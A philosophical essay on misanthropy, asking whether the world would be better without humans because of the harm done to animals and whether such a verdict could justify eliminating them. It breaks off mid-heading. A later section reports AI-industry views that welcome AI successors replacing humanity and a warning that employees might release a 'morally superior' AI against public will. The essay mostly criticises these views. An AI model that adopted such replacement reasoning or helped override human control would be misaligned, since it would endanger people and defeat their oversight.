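Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, sets out what this requires. A critic can accept that people have terrible failings and then try to confine them to psychopaths, say, or to periods of civil war. Kidd calls this a confinement strategy. To defeat it, he says, the misanthrope must show that the failings have two features, which he takes from Cooper:

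- Ubiquity: the failings exist throughout almost the whole human world.
- Entrenchment: they are built into institutions and ways of life, so a little moral effort can't remove them.

Meat production seems to be both widespread and entrenched. Every country slaughters animals for food, and children who eat school lunches take part in the system years before they can question it. Supermarkets, farm loans and family recipes help keep it going. Kidd agrees with Cooper's verdict on how humans treat animals. He adds that misanthropes need no theory of human nature, because they are judging what human life has become. People might be decent by nature and still live in ways that make cruelty normal.

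### Weighing the good against the harm

Todd May takes the second approach, comparing what humans contribute with what they do to animals. In his 2018 essay, he lists factory farming, climate change and the spread of people into animals' habitats among the main harms. He weighs these against goods that only humans bring into the world, such as art and science, and asks how much animal suffering and death we would accept to save those goods. He thinks any reasonable answer is far less than the harm humans actually do, unless humans matter vastly more than animals.

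May never says what amount would be reasonable, or how many hens' lives in cages a symphony could justify. People's answers would range from none to any number. May's conclusion is plausible if animal suffering counts for much at all, but he hasn't shown how much it counts.

Svoboda, who invented the distant planet with the selfish dominant species, also weighs good against bad, but he weighs deeds. He defends what he calls an Asymmetry Thesis, that a bad deed counts for more than a good one even when the harm and the benefit are exactly equal. (This is unrelated to the asymmetry objection.)

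The thesis fits how people judge one another. A surgeon who murders a stranger does not make up for it by having saved a patient the day before. Svoboda also follows Kant in thinking that decent behaviour is often easy. Most people have nothing to gain from punching strangers, so they deserve little credit for not doing it. Their motives are tested when doing right requires them to give something up, such as cheap meat.

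The surgeon is a murderer, but after that week as many people are alive as if the surgeon had stayed at home. So someone's terrible moral record doesn't prove that their existence makes the world worse. Svoboda's thesis supports a harsh judgment of human conduct, but not the claim about the state of the world that V2 requires.

### Whether the whole species is guilty

Humanity includes newborn babies, Jain monks who sweep insects from their path to avoid treading on them, and the owners of broiler farms. It seems unfair to find them all guilty of the same thing. Responsibility also differs greatly between countries. Faunalytics reports that China slaughters nearly twice as many land animals as the United States, but it has more than four times as many people, so it slaughters less than half as many per person. Slaughter isn't the same as consumption, since some countries export much of their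 meat, but the gap is still large.

Kidd describes two replies in his review of Cooper. The first is that cruelty is one vice among many. Few people work in slaughterhouses, but many benefit from them and prefer not to know what happens inside. The second is that institutions cause much of the harm, so the misanthrope condemns a shared way of life instead of adding up individual crimes. Kidd notes in his later article that misanthropes can admire particular people. Jonathan Swift, for example, wrote that he hated "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas.

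The second reply works if the verdict is about character. We can call a police force corrupt without believing that every officer takes bribes, but the force's corruption would not justify punishing officers at random. Similarly, "humanity treats animals viciously" can be a fair description of the species without implying that every human is guilty.

A more hopeful objection is that humans are improving. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people have become much less violent towards both animals and each other. Cooper replies that Pinker's evidence on animals is too narrow, because it covers only reductions in violence, a few practices such as hunting, and one country, the United States.

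The slaughter figures support Cooper. Faunalytics found that the number of land animals killed rose by about 1.85% in 2024, while the human population grew by only 0.87%. This is partly because people are eating more chicken, and it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. The number of farmed fish killed has risen even faster, from roughly 14 billion in 1990 to 124 billion in 2019.

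The news from the European Union is better, but progress has been slow. Almost 1.4 million people signed a petition to end the caging of farm animals, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that date. According to its *End the Cage Age* page, the Commission now intends to propose new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026, including an end to the systematic killing of male chicks. Rules for pigs would follow in 2027. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that leaked plans would allow a 12-year transition. Hens live for a year or two on egg farms, so many generations would be caged before the change was complete.

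Progress of this kind matters because it shows that entrenched practices can change, though it does not cancel the present record of harm. Kidd describes misanthropy as a verdict on humankind "as it has come to be", so a misanthrope should be prepared to withdraw the verdict if people changed enough. Cooper doubts that people will change that much. He considers plans to remake society or sharply reduce the human population fanciful, and recommends smaller changes to one's own life, such as learning to pay attention to birds.

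### Whether animals are a fair standard

Cooper also judges humans to be morally worse than other animals. He argues that animals have some virtues, including compassion, loyalty and gratitude, and almost no vices. For example, a Labrador shows compassion when it senses its owner's sadness and lays its head on the owner's knee, but Labradors are not vain and do not deceive themselves about where their food comes from.

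Cats that toy with mice seem to be a counterexample. Cooper suggests that they are confused because their owners praise them for killing a rat and smack them for killing a robin. This is hard to believe, since cats without owners also play with their prey. His better reply is that even if a few animals have vices, vices are not typical of animals the way they are of humans.

A deeper problem is that a creature that can't do wrong deserves no credit for being innocent. Cooper can answer that a dog is capable of kindness. But if a dog's behaviour towards a sad owner counts as compassion, it is hard to see why a chimpanzee's behaviour could never count as cruelty. In the 1970s, chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania hunted down and killed the members of a neighbouring group one by one.

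People think it wrong to hurt an animal for a trivial reason, and many would report a neighbour who kicked a dog. They do badly by their own standard, so the misanthrope can criticise them without showing that chimpanzees do any better.

### A tally with invented numbers

Someone who wants to defend V2 by adding up welfare has to compare the world as it is with the world as it would be without humans. A simple version of the sum is:

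D = Hh + aFf − bWw

H is the number of humans, and h is how well the average human life goes, which is negative if the life is bad for the person living it. F and f are the same for farmed animals, which would hardly exist without humans. W is the number of extra wild animals that would exist without humans, and w is how well their lives would go. The weights a and b are how much the welfare of a farmed animal and a wild animal, respectively, counts compared with a human's. If D is positive, the world is better with humans in it.

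Suppose there are 10 humans with lives worth +10 each, 100 farmed animals with lives worth −5 each, and 1,000 missing wild animals whose lives would be worth either +1 or −1 each. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The sum is D = 100 − 500a − 1,000b if wild lives are good, and D = 100 − 500a + 1,000b if they are bad.

| Weight of a farmed animal (a) | Weight of a wild animal (b) | D if wild lives are good | D if wild lives are bad |
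|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | +40 | +60 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −160 | −140 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −50 | +150 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −650 | +350 |

When wild animals count for very little, as in the first two rows, whether humans make the world better or worse depends on how much a farmed animal counts. When wild animals count for more, it depends on whether their lives are good. The last row, where animals count the most, contains both the worst and the best results for humans.

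The real weights are very uncertain. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities compared how intensely different species can feel pleasure and pain. Its middle estimate for a chicken was about a third of the human range, but plausible values ran from almost nothing to nearly the full human range. An error of that size could easily reverse the result.

Separate weights for farmed and wild animals also need a justification. Pain is as bad for a wild duck as for a farmed one, so the weight for wild animals (b) should be lower than the weight for farmed animals (a) only if the wild animals are mostly kinds that feel less, such as insects. Giving ducks more weight than beetles simply because they are ducks would be speciesism.

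Many philosophers would reject this calculation. Tom Regan thought that benefits to some individuals cannot make up for violating the rights of others, so a happy human life would not offset the wrong done to a caged hen. If he was right, humans may be doing a grave wrong even when D is positive. By the same reasoning, a negative D would not justify killing humans.

### If most wild lives are bad

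The virus argument usually assumes that wild animals do better when humans leave them alone. Many would avoid a violent death at human hands, and the species that people are driving out would recover. But some philosophers and economists suspect that most wild animals have lives so short and painful that they would be better off never having been born.

Their main reason is that insects, frogs and most fish have far more young than can survive. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a season. If the cod population stays roughly stable, only about two of a pair's lifetime offspring survive to replace them. Nearly all the others die early, often because they starve or are eaten. If each of these young can suffer, and suffers more in dying than it enjoys in its few days of life, then most wild lives are bad.

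In that case, humans may reduce suffering when they displace wildlife. For example, a car park has fewer insects than a meadow. The writer Brian Tomasik has argued, with many reservations, that humanity's effects on the environment may on balance reduce the suffering of wild animals. Removing humans would end factory farming, but total suffering could still rise, because wild animals would return to fields and cities and breed and die there in enormous numbers.

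The reasoning has several weak points. First, the young may not feel anything. A newly hatched cod larva is a few millimetres long and has a very simple nervous system, and many eggs are eaten before they hatch. If only older animals can suffer, the huge number of early deaths matters much less.

A correction has also weakened the argument from numbers. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical model of evolution and concluded from it that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the model. The corrected model does not show which is greater.

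The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argued in 2023 that many wild animals may live much better than pessimists suppose. A death from a predator may last minutes, while an animal that reaches adulthood may have months or years of feeding, resting and playing. They think both sides are relying mostly on intuition until scientists can measure welfare in the wild. Extreme confidence that wild lives are bad is therefore unjustified. If the virus argument rests on animal welfare, it needs confidence that wild lives are good, which is also unjustified.

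Humans' effect on the number of wild animals is also unclear. Draining a marsh kills mosquitoes and frogs, but the frogs would have eaten other insects. Overfishing removes large fish and can leave more of the small fish they ate. So even someone certain that wild lives are bad could not assume that each new road reduces suffering.

Others object that suffering is not all that matters. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), argue that wild animals form their own communities, which humans should respect much as they respect other nations. On this view, destroying a forest wrongs the animals in it even if it spares their descendants a hard life. A rights theorist might add that we would never call bulldozing a poor town a kindness to the children its residents would have had.

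If human expansion reduces suffering in the wild, it does so by accident. A developer who clears a wood for a shopping centre isn't trying to spare the caterpillars from suffering, so Cooper's verdict on human character would stand even if V2 were false. If the imagined judge wanted only to end suffering and believed that most wild lives were bad, it would have a reason to remove wild animals as well as people.

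Humans are also the only animals known to have deliberately reduced disease in a wild species on a large scale. Since 1978, European governments have scattered bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat, and the disease has disappeared from most of western and central Europe. The governments did this mainly to protect people and livestock, but the vaccine also spared foxes a painful death.

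## What would be lost if there were no humans

A tally of welfare counts human lives only by how well they go for the people living them. Many philosophers think far more would be lost with humans, including music, science and perhaps morality. An impartial judge that knew the facts would have to weigh these losses against the harm humans do to animals.

### Three views of extinction

Almost everyone agrees that killing all humans would be terrible for the people killed. Émile Torres sorts philosophers by what they would add to this:

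- Equivalence views: extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. There is nothing bad about Being Extinct.
- Further-loss views: Being Extinct is bad as well, because of everything that would be missing.
- Pro-extinctionist views: Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, although Going Extinct might be dreadful.

Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Nearly all these philosophers agree that it gets worse with every death, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On an equivalence view the badness stops rising, on a further-loss view it jumps, and on a pro-extinctionist view the situation starts to improve.

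If everyone stopped having children, humanity would end without anyone dying early, so this case shows more clearly how the three views differ. Jan Narveson thought people had no obligation to keep the species going. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". David Benatar would welcome it. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. On this view, an empty world would have something good about it and nothing bad.

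Torres mostly favours an equivalence view. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain and death, and traumatise people. Only pain, death and trauma count for a contractualist, because people who never exist cannot reject anything.

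The trauma of expecting extinction could be severe. Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do, such as searching for a cure for cancer. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his conclusion that, in this specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. An equivalence theorist can accept this, because it concerns people alive before the end. But if a judge killed everyone without warning, nobody would feel this despair.

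### Parfit's two wars

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people believe the reverse.

At today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people and leave about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. The survivors could have descendants. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If a billion years were a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would last less than half a second.

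He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. Others, who care less about the sum of happiness than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of the highest achievements, which were still to come.

The comparison depends on what the survivors would go on to do. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. She suspects most people would ask what the point was. If the 83 million could never recover either, the two wars would differ much less.

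It also depends on whether the future would be good. In a later book, Parfit wrote that our descendants might make it very good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that this is much weaker than saying they will. Parfit's comparison therefore shows that more is at stake, but not whether it is better to preserve humanity or eliminate it. A judge that expected humans to go on caging animals for a billion years could use the same arithmetic to argue for eliminating humanity soon.

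### Happy lives that nobody would live

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people extinction might prevent. He assumed that humanity could last another 10 million years, with a steady population and an average lifespan of 100 years. With a population of about 5 billion, the sum is:

5 billion × 10 million ÷ 100 = 500 trillion people

That is about 60,000 times the number alive today. According to the Total View, an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of welfare, so each of these lives would make the world better if it was happy. On this view, extinction would be a vast loss even if nobody suffered.

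Many people reject the Total View because creating a happy person doesn't seem to help anyone the way saving a life does. A couple who decide not to have a child have not deprived that child of anything. The Total View also implies that it would be just as good for trillions of people to live at once and then die out as for the same number to live equally happy lives over millions of years. But most people who want humanity to survive want it to last, and don't want to crowd the planet.

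Neutrality about new people must mean that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. Suppose that Ann might never be born, might have a life worth 60, or might have a life worth 80. If both lives left the world exactly as good as if she had never been born, they would be equally good for the world, but the life worth 80 is clearly better for her.

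Mogensen points out that this kind of neutrality can prevent other goods from making one future better than another. Suppose a future with people also contains wonderful music. The music improves that future, but the future as a whole may still be neither better nor worse than one without people. Someone who dismisses happy future lives because of neutrality may therefore be unable to say that art or science makes human survival better overall.

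Without humans, there is also a limit to the suffering on Earth, because the brightening sun will boil the seas in one or two billion years and end it all. Humans might take life to other planets before then, which could greatly increase either happiness or misery in the universe. A cautious judge might not want to take that risk.

### A species worth keeping

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value and that the right response is to sustain it. He bases this value on a unique set of human capacities, including complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to make and enjoy art. This reason to keep humanity going doesn't rely on adding up happy lives.

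This explains why someone might want humanity to last without wanting the largest possible population. A person who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to survive, not to have more sphinxes. But Finneron-Burns points out that humanity is more like a forest than a sphinx, because its members die. Anyone who wants humanity to last has to want at least some new people, just as anyone who wants to keep a forest has to let new trees grow.

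*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that views which give humanity value beyond the welfare of future people inevitably run into conflicts. For example, if a worldwide tyranny made every future life wretched, the value of the species would be a reason to continue, while the welfare of its members would be a reason to stop. Frick avoids the worst of this conflict by saying that we should want humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not in misery. But if flourishing matters, a judge may ask whether flourishing that does so much harm to others counts.

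### Unfinished work

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because it would interrupt projects that take many generations, such as finding a complete scientific theory of the universe. In 1971 the historian I. F. Clarke listed world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law among humanity's unfinished tasks. Parfit thought ethics might make more progress than any other subject, because people had studied it systematically without religion only since about 1960.

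Mogensen doubts that the greatest achievements must lie ahead, and wonders whether anyone will ever surpass Shakespeare or Bach. He also discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's suggestion that excellence should be averaged instead of added up. On this view, Francis Ford Coppola's directing career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films and *Apocalypse Now*. Similarly, a short and brilliant human history could be better than a long one that ends in comfortable mediocrity.

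Averaging is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would imply that a village of decent amateur musicians makes the world's music worse by playing. But Mogensen's doubt about future masterpieces doesn't depend on averaging.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear war, thought extinction would also destroy the past, since once nobody remembered the dead, it would be as if they had never lived. This seems wrong, because it will always be true that they lived, and most people drop out of living memory within about a century anyway.

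A judge that doesn't share a project has no obvious reason to care whether anyone completes it. But it might care about one that Kidd raises in his review of May's book for Daily Philosophy, where he asks whether humans should stay to repair some of the damage they have done. An animal that humans have harmed could benefit from that work, even if it has no interest in physics. Kidd adds, though, that humans have been much keener to cause damage than to repair it, so the judge would need some evidence that they were going to start repairing it.

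### Beauty, truth and the good life

Todd May calls human extinction a tragedy because of what humans bring to the world. Drawing on the philosophers Sarah Buss and Samuel Scheffler, he argues that humans create and appreciate beauty, discover truths and reflect on how to live well. If no other beings can do these things, he says, the world would become "a bit hollowed out" without us.

Scheffler connects valuing something with wanting it to last. A person who values singing, close friendships and family celebrations can't be indifferent to the news that they will all soon stop for good. This shows what humans' own values commit them to, but it gives a judge that never cared about singing no reason to start caring.

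One objection is that nobody would be left to miss these things. May answers that we make music because we think it is worthwhile, so if we are right, a world without it lacks something worthwhile. An equivalence theorist can accept that music is good for any people there are and still deny that there ought to be people to hear it, just as we can think a raincoat is good to have in the rain without having a reason to want rain.

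May compares these goods with human lives to weigh them against the suffering of animals. He argues that we shouldn't sacrifice even one innocent person to save the works of Shakespeare, and that if a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, hardly anyone would rescue the paintings before the visitors.

These examples compare works of art with people, so they don't quite fit extinction, which would also remove the people and everyone who could ever write or enjoy another play. That would be much worse than losing Shakespeare. It might still not outweigh what happens to tens of billions of animals a year, but we can't tell from the Louvre example.

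Kidd objects that humans also create ugliness, falsehood and evil, using the same abilities. Running a slaughterhouse takes reason and cooperation, just as running an orchestra does. He also finds claims about the value of human experience vague, but the suffering horribly definite.

May admits he can't prove his case and can only invite readers to see the world as he does. A human reader can remember a favourite song, but a judge might know every fact about that song, including how it affects human brains, without ever having enjoyed any song.

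### The foothold of responsibility

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do. He called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" and concluded that people must never act in ways that would destroy the future possibility of such life.

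Humans have a role that no other known animal could take over. Toby Ord similarly writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that if humans fail, the world will lose the beings who can examine it and decide to do what is best.

But responsibility may be valuable mainly because of what responsible beings protect. A village with no disputes is no worse off without a magistrate. Similarly, a world without humans would have no injustice to put right, but it would still contain disease, hunger and other suffering that only a responsible being could choose to relieve. The value of humans' capacity for responsibility therefore depends partly on whether they use it.

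The imagined judge creates another problem for Jonas. A judge that is rational in the thick sense can also act for moral reasons, so responsibility would survive without humans, while one that is rational only in the thin sense may not care whether responsibility survives. Jonas's argument is therefore most convincing when the threat to humans is an asteroid or their own weapons, because then there is no judge to take their place.

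### Whether value needs a valuer

Further-loss views say that a world without people would be worse, but some people doubt that anything can be better or worse when nobody is there to value it. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) retells an example by the philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) that tests this idea. In it, the last man on Earth spends his remaining days painlessly destroying every animal, plant and microbe he can find.

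Most people feel he is doing something wrong. Routley argued that traditional Western ethics couldn't explain why, because it allowed people to do as they wished if they harmed nobody else and did themselves no irreparable harm. He called this attitude "human chauvinism".

The Ethics Centre says that even utilitarians, who care about animal suffering, can't criticise the last man because he causes none. That seems mistaken, since a painless death still takes away whatever an animal would have enjoyed. The example is more revealing if it leaves animals out. Mary Anne Warren compared a virus that kills all humans and animals with one that also kills all plants, and thought the second would be worse. Many people share her reaction, though less confidently. Their reaction may partly be a judgment of character, because a man who burns down the last forest for no reason is callous whatever trees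 are worth.

Human extinction would end everything valuable about human lives and experiences. If Routley and Warren are right, though, forests and the rest of nature would still have value.

Foxes would still feel pain if humans went extinct, and that pain would be bad for them even if no one were there to say so. Extinction would therefore leave some things good or bad, even though the view that value needs a valuer might seem to imply otherwise. If it left nothing good or bad, no one could call the world better or worse without humans, so V2 would fail along with the further-loss views.

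A third possibility is that value depends on valuers, but they need not exist at the same time as what they value. Parents care about how their children will fare after the parents die. Similarly, people alive today can prefer a future with living forests to one with burnt forests, even if neither has any people in it. The judge can also have preferences about the future, and it may rank human survival very differently from how people do.

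### Taking the human side

Bernard Williams denied that humans have to win such a contest. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he argued that people who ask whether humans are really important are often looking for a cosmic point of view that doesn't exist. Without one, humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They matter to one another, and they don't need cosmic importance to justify caring about their own kind.

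Williams also distrusted the idea of an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world at once. He thought that anyone who really took in that suffering and acted on it would want to destroy the planet. This would kill the animals too, so such an observer would be a poor model for people who want to protect them.

Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better off without humans and prepare to remove them. He thought the right question for any humans who found the aliens' reasoning sound would be which side they were on.

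Peter Singer and other critics object that nationalists and racists ask the same question. Williams answered that racists have usually felt the need to claim something more about the people they despise, for example that they are less intelligent, whereas "he's a human being" often seems a good enough reason to help a stranger. People do talk this way, but that doesn't show they are right to give no further reason.

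Loyalty to humans can't persuade a judge that isn't human, but Williams's denial of a cosmic point of view is more useful. If he is right, a judge that condemns humanity can't claim to speak for the universe. It has its own concerns, as humans do, and humans who reject its verdict aren't necessarily mistaken.

### Replacement by better beings

Frick, May and Jonas all value humans at least partly for what humans can do. Finneron-Burns shows a possible consequence of this view by imagining a virus that leaves people alive but destroys their ability to reason. If the virus would end humanity even though *Homo sapiens* survives, then perhaps humanity could also continue without *Homo sapiens*, in machines that think, feel and make art. In 2017, Derek Shiller argued that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should bring about human extinction so that resources can go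 to them.

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Dietrich reached a similar conclusion, partly by arguing that humans are driving other species to extinction and treat one another terribly. He thinks education won't cure this, because evolution built tendencies such as child abuse and rape into human psychology. He therefore proposes building machines that have our art, science and best moral theories but lack these tendencies, after which humans would "exit, stage left".

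Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would be good but dull. They would inherit a finished scientific outlook and never see thunder as the work of a god, so they might feel no wonder and create nothing. He replies that philosophy would keep them from being dull, because they would be unable to explain why they were conscious and would find the nature of morality as puzzling as we do.

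His pessimism about education is less convincing. Other researchers have sharply disputed his evolutionary account of rape. Even if violence has evolved causes, it varies greatly with how people live, and murder rates in western Europe are less than a tenth of what they were in the late Middle Ages. He also doesn't explain why humans would have to leave. If the machines were as kind as he hopes, they could presumably share the planet and help humans behave better.

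Some prominent people in the AI industry now welcome successors to humanity, or at least don't mind the idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe", even if AIs killed us all, and has said that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" and accused Elon Musk of speciesism for siding with humans. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, wants more intelligence in the universe and considers "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" too restrictive.

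Page and Verdon both rely partly on an appeal to nature. Verdon says we should follow the "will of the universe". But a more intelligent successor might be cruel or might feel nothing.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue from well-being rather than from what is natural. Digital minds might turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans do, so "total well-being would be much greater" in a world populated mainly by them. They don't propose leaving humans with nothing, and one arrangement they describe gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

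AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks this way of thinking. It compares such digital minds to the "utility monster" from an old objection to utilitarianism, which gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to give it all they had. It warns that utilitarian employees at AI companies might release an AI they considered morally superior, even after the public had voted to keep humans in charge. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Critch thinks another 5% or so accept it because AI would be fitter to survive.

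These figures are one person's guesses. The article also concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees it names would endorse extinction, so its evidence of a threat inside the companies is weak. But its point about the theory is sound. If only total welfare matters, and machines could get ten times as much happiness as humans from the same resources, then the resources that keep each human alive would produce more happiness if they went to machines.

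AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism instead, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This would protect humans from other humans, but it could be disastrous if the imagined judge followed it, because a judge with no connection to humans would have no reason to care about them.

### People as containers

Replacing humanity with happier machines would end billions of lives for the benefit of beings who would have missed nothing if nobody had built them. The argument for replacement assumes that what matters is the amount of happiness, not who has it. But when parents lose a child and later have a happier one, they have not got back the child they lost, and the second child's happiness does nothing for the first. The machines' happiness would likewise do nothing for the people they replaced.

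Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, although they hope that humanity will one day create minds greater than its own. They say that killing everyone who stands in the way of a vision of the future is what a supervillain would do. They also doubt that the vision would come true, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one might not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that covers whole galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Yudkowsky and Soares see no need to choose between humans and new kinds of minds, since they could live alongside one another.

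This is a good reply to anyone who would kill people to make room for machines, but it protects individuals, not the species. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and left the planet to Dietrich's machines, nobody's life would have been sacrificed for a machine's. Finneron-Burns still thinks something important would end, because humanity, as she defines it, includes human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She suggests explaining why the bodies matter by appealing, as Williams did, to the kinship humans feel with their own kind, but the judge doesn't feel that kinship.

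The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Someone who loves a particular painting by Fra Angelico would not burn it to get a slightly finer one. Sometimes we value a thing because of our own relationship to it, as with a grandmother's ring. But Cohen thought we can also value a particular thing for what it is, without any personal tie, so even a judge with no loyalty to humans could have this reason to preserve humanity.

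Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves the protection of Cohen's bias, which applies only to things that are valuable on the whole and which Cohen did not extend to unjust institutions. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy after the Holocaust, because the species had "lost its worthy status" by committing it. But Nozick's judgment applies to the victims as well as their murderers, which seems a strange way to condemn what happened to them.

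Mogensen also notes that Cohen's bias applies to the species and ecosystems humans are destroying. Biologists expect new species to evolve after a mass extinction, much as tropical rainforests developed after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. But a judge that shared Cohen's bias would not think new species made up for the loss of the tiger, just as it would not think better machines made up for the loss of humanity.

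## Whether a bad verdict would justify elimination

Even if V2 is true and the world would be better without humans, the virus argument still needs V3, the premise that anything whose existence makes the world worse is eliminable. Most people who have argued that humanity should end reject V3. They want humans to stop having children, but they condemn killing.

### Benatar's case against having children

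Anti-natalism is the view that having children is always or usually wrong. Its best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, first argued for it from the harm that life does to the child. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, turned to the harm that the child will do to others:

- B1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
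- B2. Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
- Conclusion: people have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

Most of Benatar's evidence is for B2. It covers genocide, torture, pollution, everyday lies and betrayals, and the treatment of animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* gives his estimate that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

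He supports B1 by arguing that if somebody bred a new kind of animal as destructive as humans, nearly everyone would condemn the breeder, even if a few of the animals were harmless. But B1 only covers what people should do about their own reproduction. It doesn't give anyone permission to kill the animals, or even to stop them from breeding.

A presumptive duty gives way when there is a good enough reason against it. A couple might say that their child will do more good than harm. Benatar sets a high standard for this excuse. He doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder, and he thinks parents can rarely know how a child will turn out, so he concludes that the duty is "very rarely if ever defeated". That seems too strong, because the 1,690 animals are a large part of what he counts against an ordinary person, and parents who don't eat meat have a fair chance of raising a child who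 doesn't either.

Even if the argument is sound, Benatar has a reason not to endorse killing. He distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and holds that no life is worth starting although many are worth continuing, such as that of a forty-year-old woman who has plans and friends and wants to see next year. Some critics doubt that there are two standards, and suggest that a life is worth starting if it will be worth continuing. If they are right, many lives are worth starting, and that is no reason to end them.

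### Dying out without killing

Benatar accepts human extinction only if people die in the ordinary course of things and leave no successors, which he calls dying-extinction. He does not accept killing-extinction, in which someone kills people until none are left.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight founded in 1991, takes the same position. Knight has said that Shakespeare's plays and Einstein's work "can't hold a candle to a tiger". Despite his low opinion of human achievement, the movement, whose slogan is "May we live long and die out", only asks people not to have children. It rejects both killing and compulsory population control.

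Nearly all pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if there were no humans, likewise condemn killing people to bring this about. Only a tiny fringe calls for murdering everyone.

Dying-extinction would also hurt people. The last generation would grow old with nobody young to harvest the crops or staff the hospitals. Knight expects these people to enjoy an abundance of resources, while one of his critics suspects they would lose the will to live. A very powerful agent could at least look after them, which humans planning to die out could not guarantee.

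Gulliver's host among the Houyhnhnms proposed castrating the young Yahoos, which would end the species without killing but also without consent. Benatar's argument doesn't support that either. B1 is about each person's own choices, and he says the law should not compel contraception, even though he thinks morality requires it. A judge that followed him could try to persuade humans to have no children but could not force them.

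### Killing in defence of animals

A stronger case for elimination starts from the victims. A passer-by may use force to stop a man from attacking a child. Perhaps the judge is like the passer-by, and the animals are like the child.

The Blog of the APA (2018) argues that animals have a right to self-defence, which can include a right to have someone else defend them. Hardman (2021), in *In Defense of Direct Action*, reaches a similar view from ordinary moral judgments. If a neighbour hears cries, looks through a basement window and sees a man mutilating a puppy, most people would think the neighbour may break in and restrain him. Hardman sees no morally relevant difference between puppies and other mammals, so the permission should extend to pigs and cows. But the permission is only presumptive, and Hardman concludes that practical considerations usually override it.

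Anyone who would restrain the man in the basement will find this premise hard to deny. But defenders may not do whatever they like to an attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out the usual conditions:

- Liability: the person harmed has no right against the harm in the circumstances, typically because that person is responsible for a wrongful threat.
- Necessity: the defender has no less harmful way of stopping the threat that is available and likely enough to work.
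- Proportionality: the harm is not excessive compared with the good it achieves.

People may sometimes harm a person who isn't liable, if doing so is clearly the lesser evil. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The person on the side track keeps the right not to be killed, so turning the trolley is justified only if the gain is much larger than the harm.

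### Infants and people who do little harm

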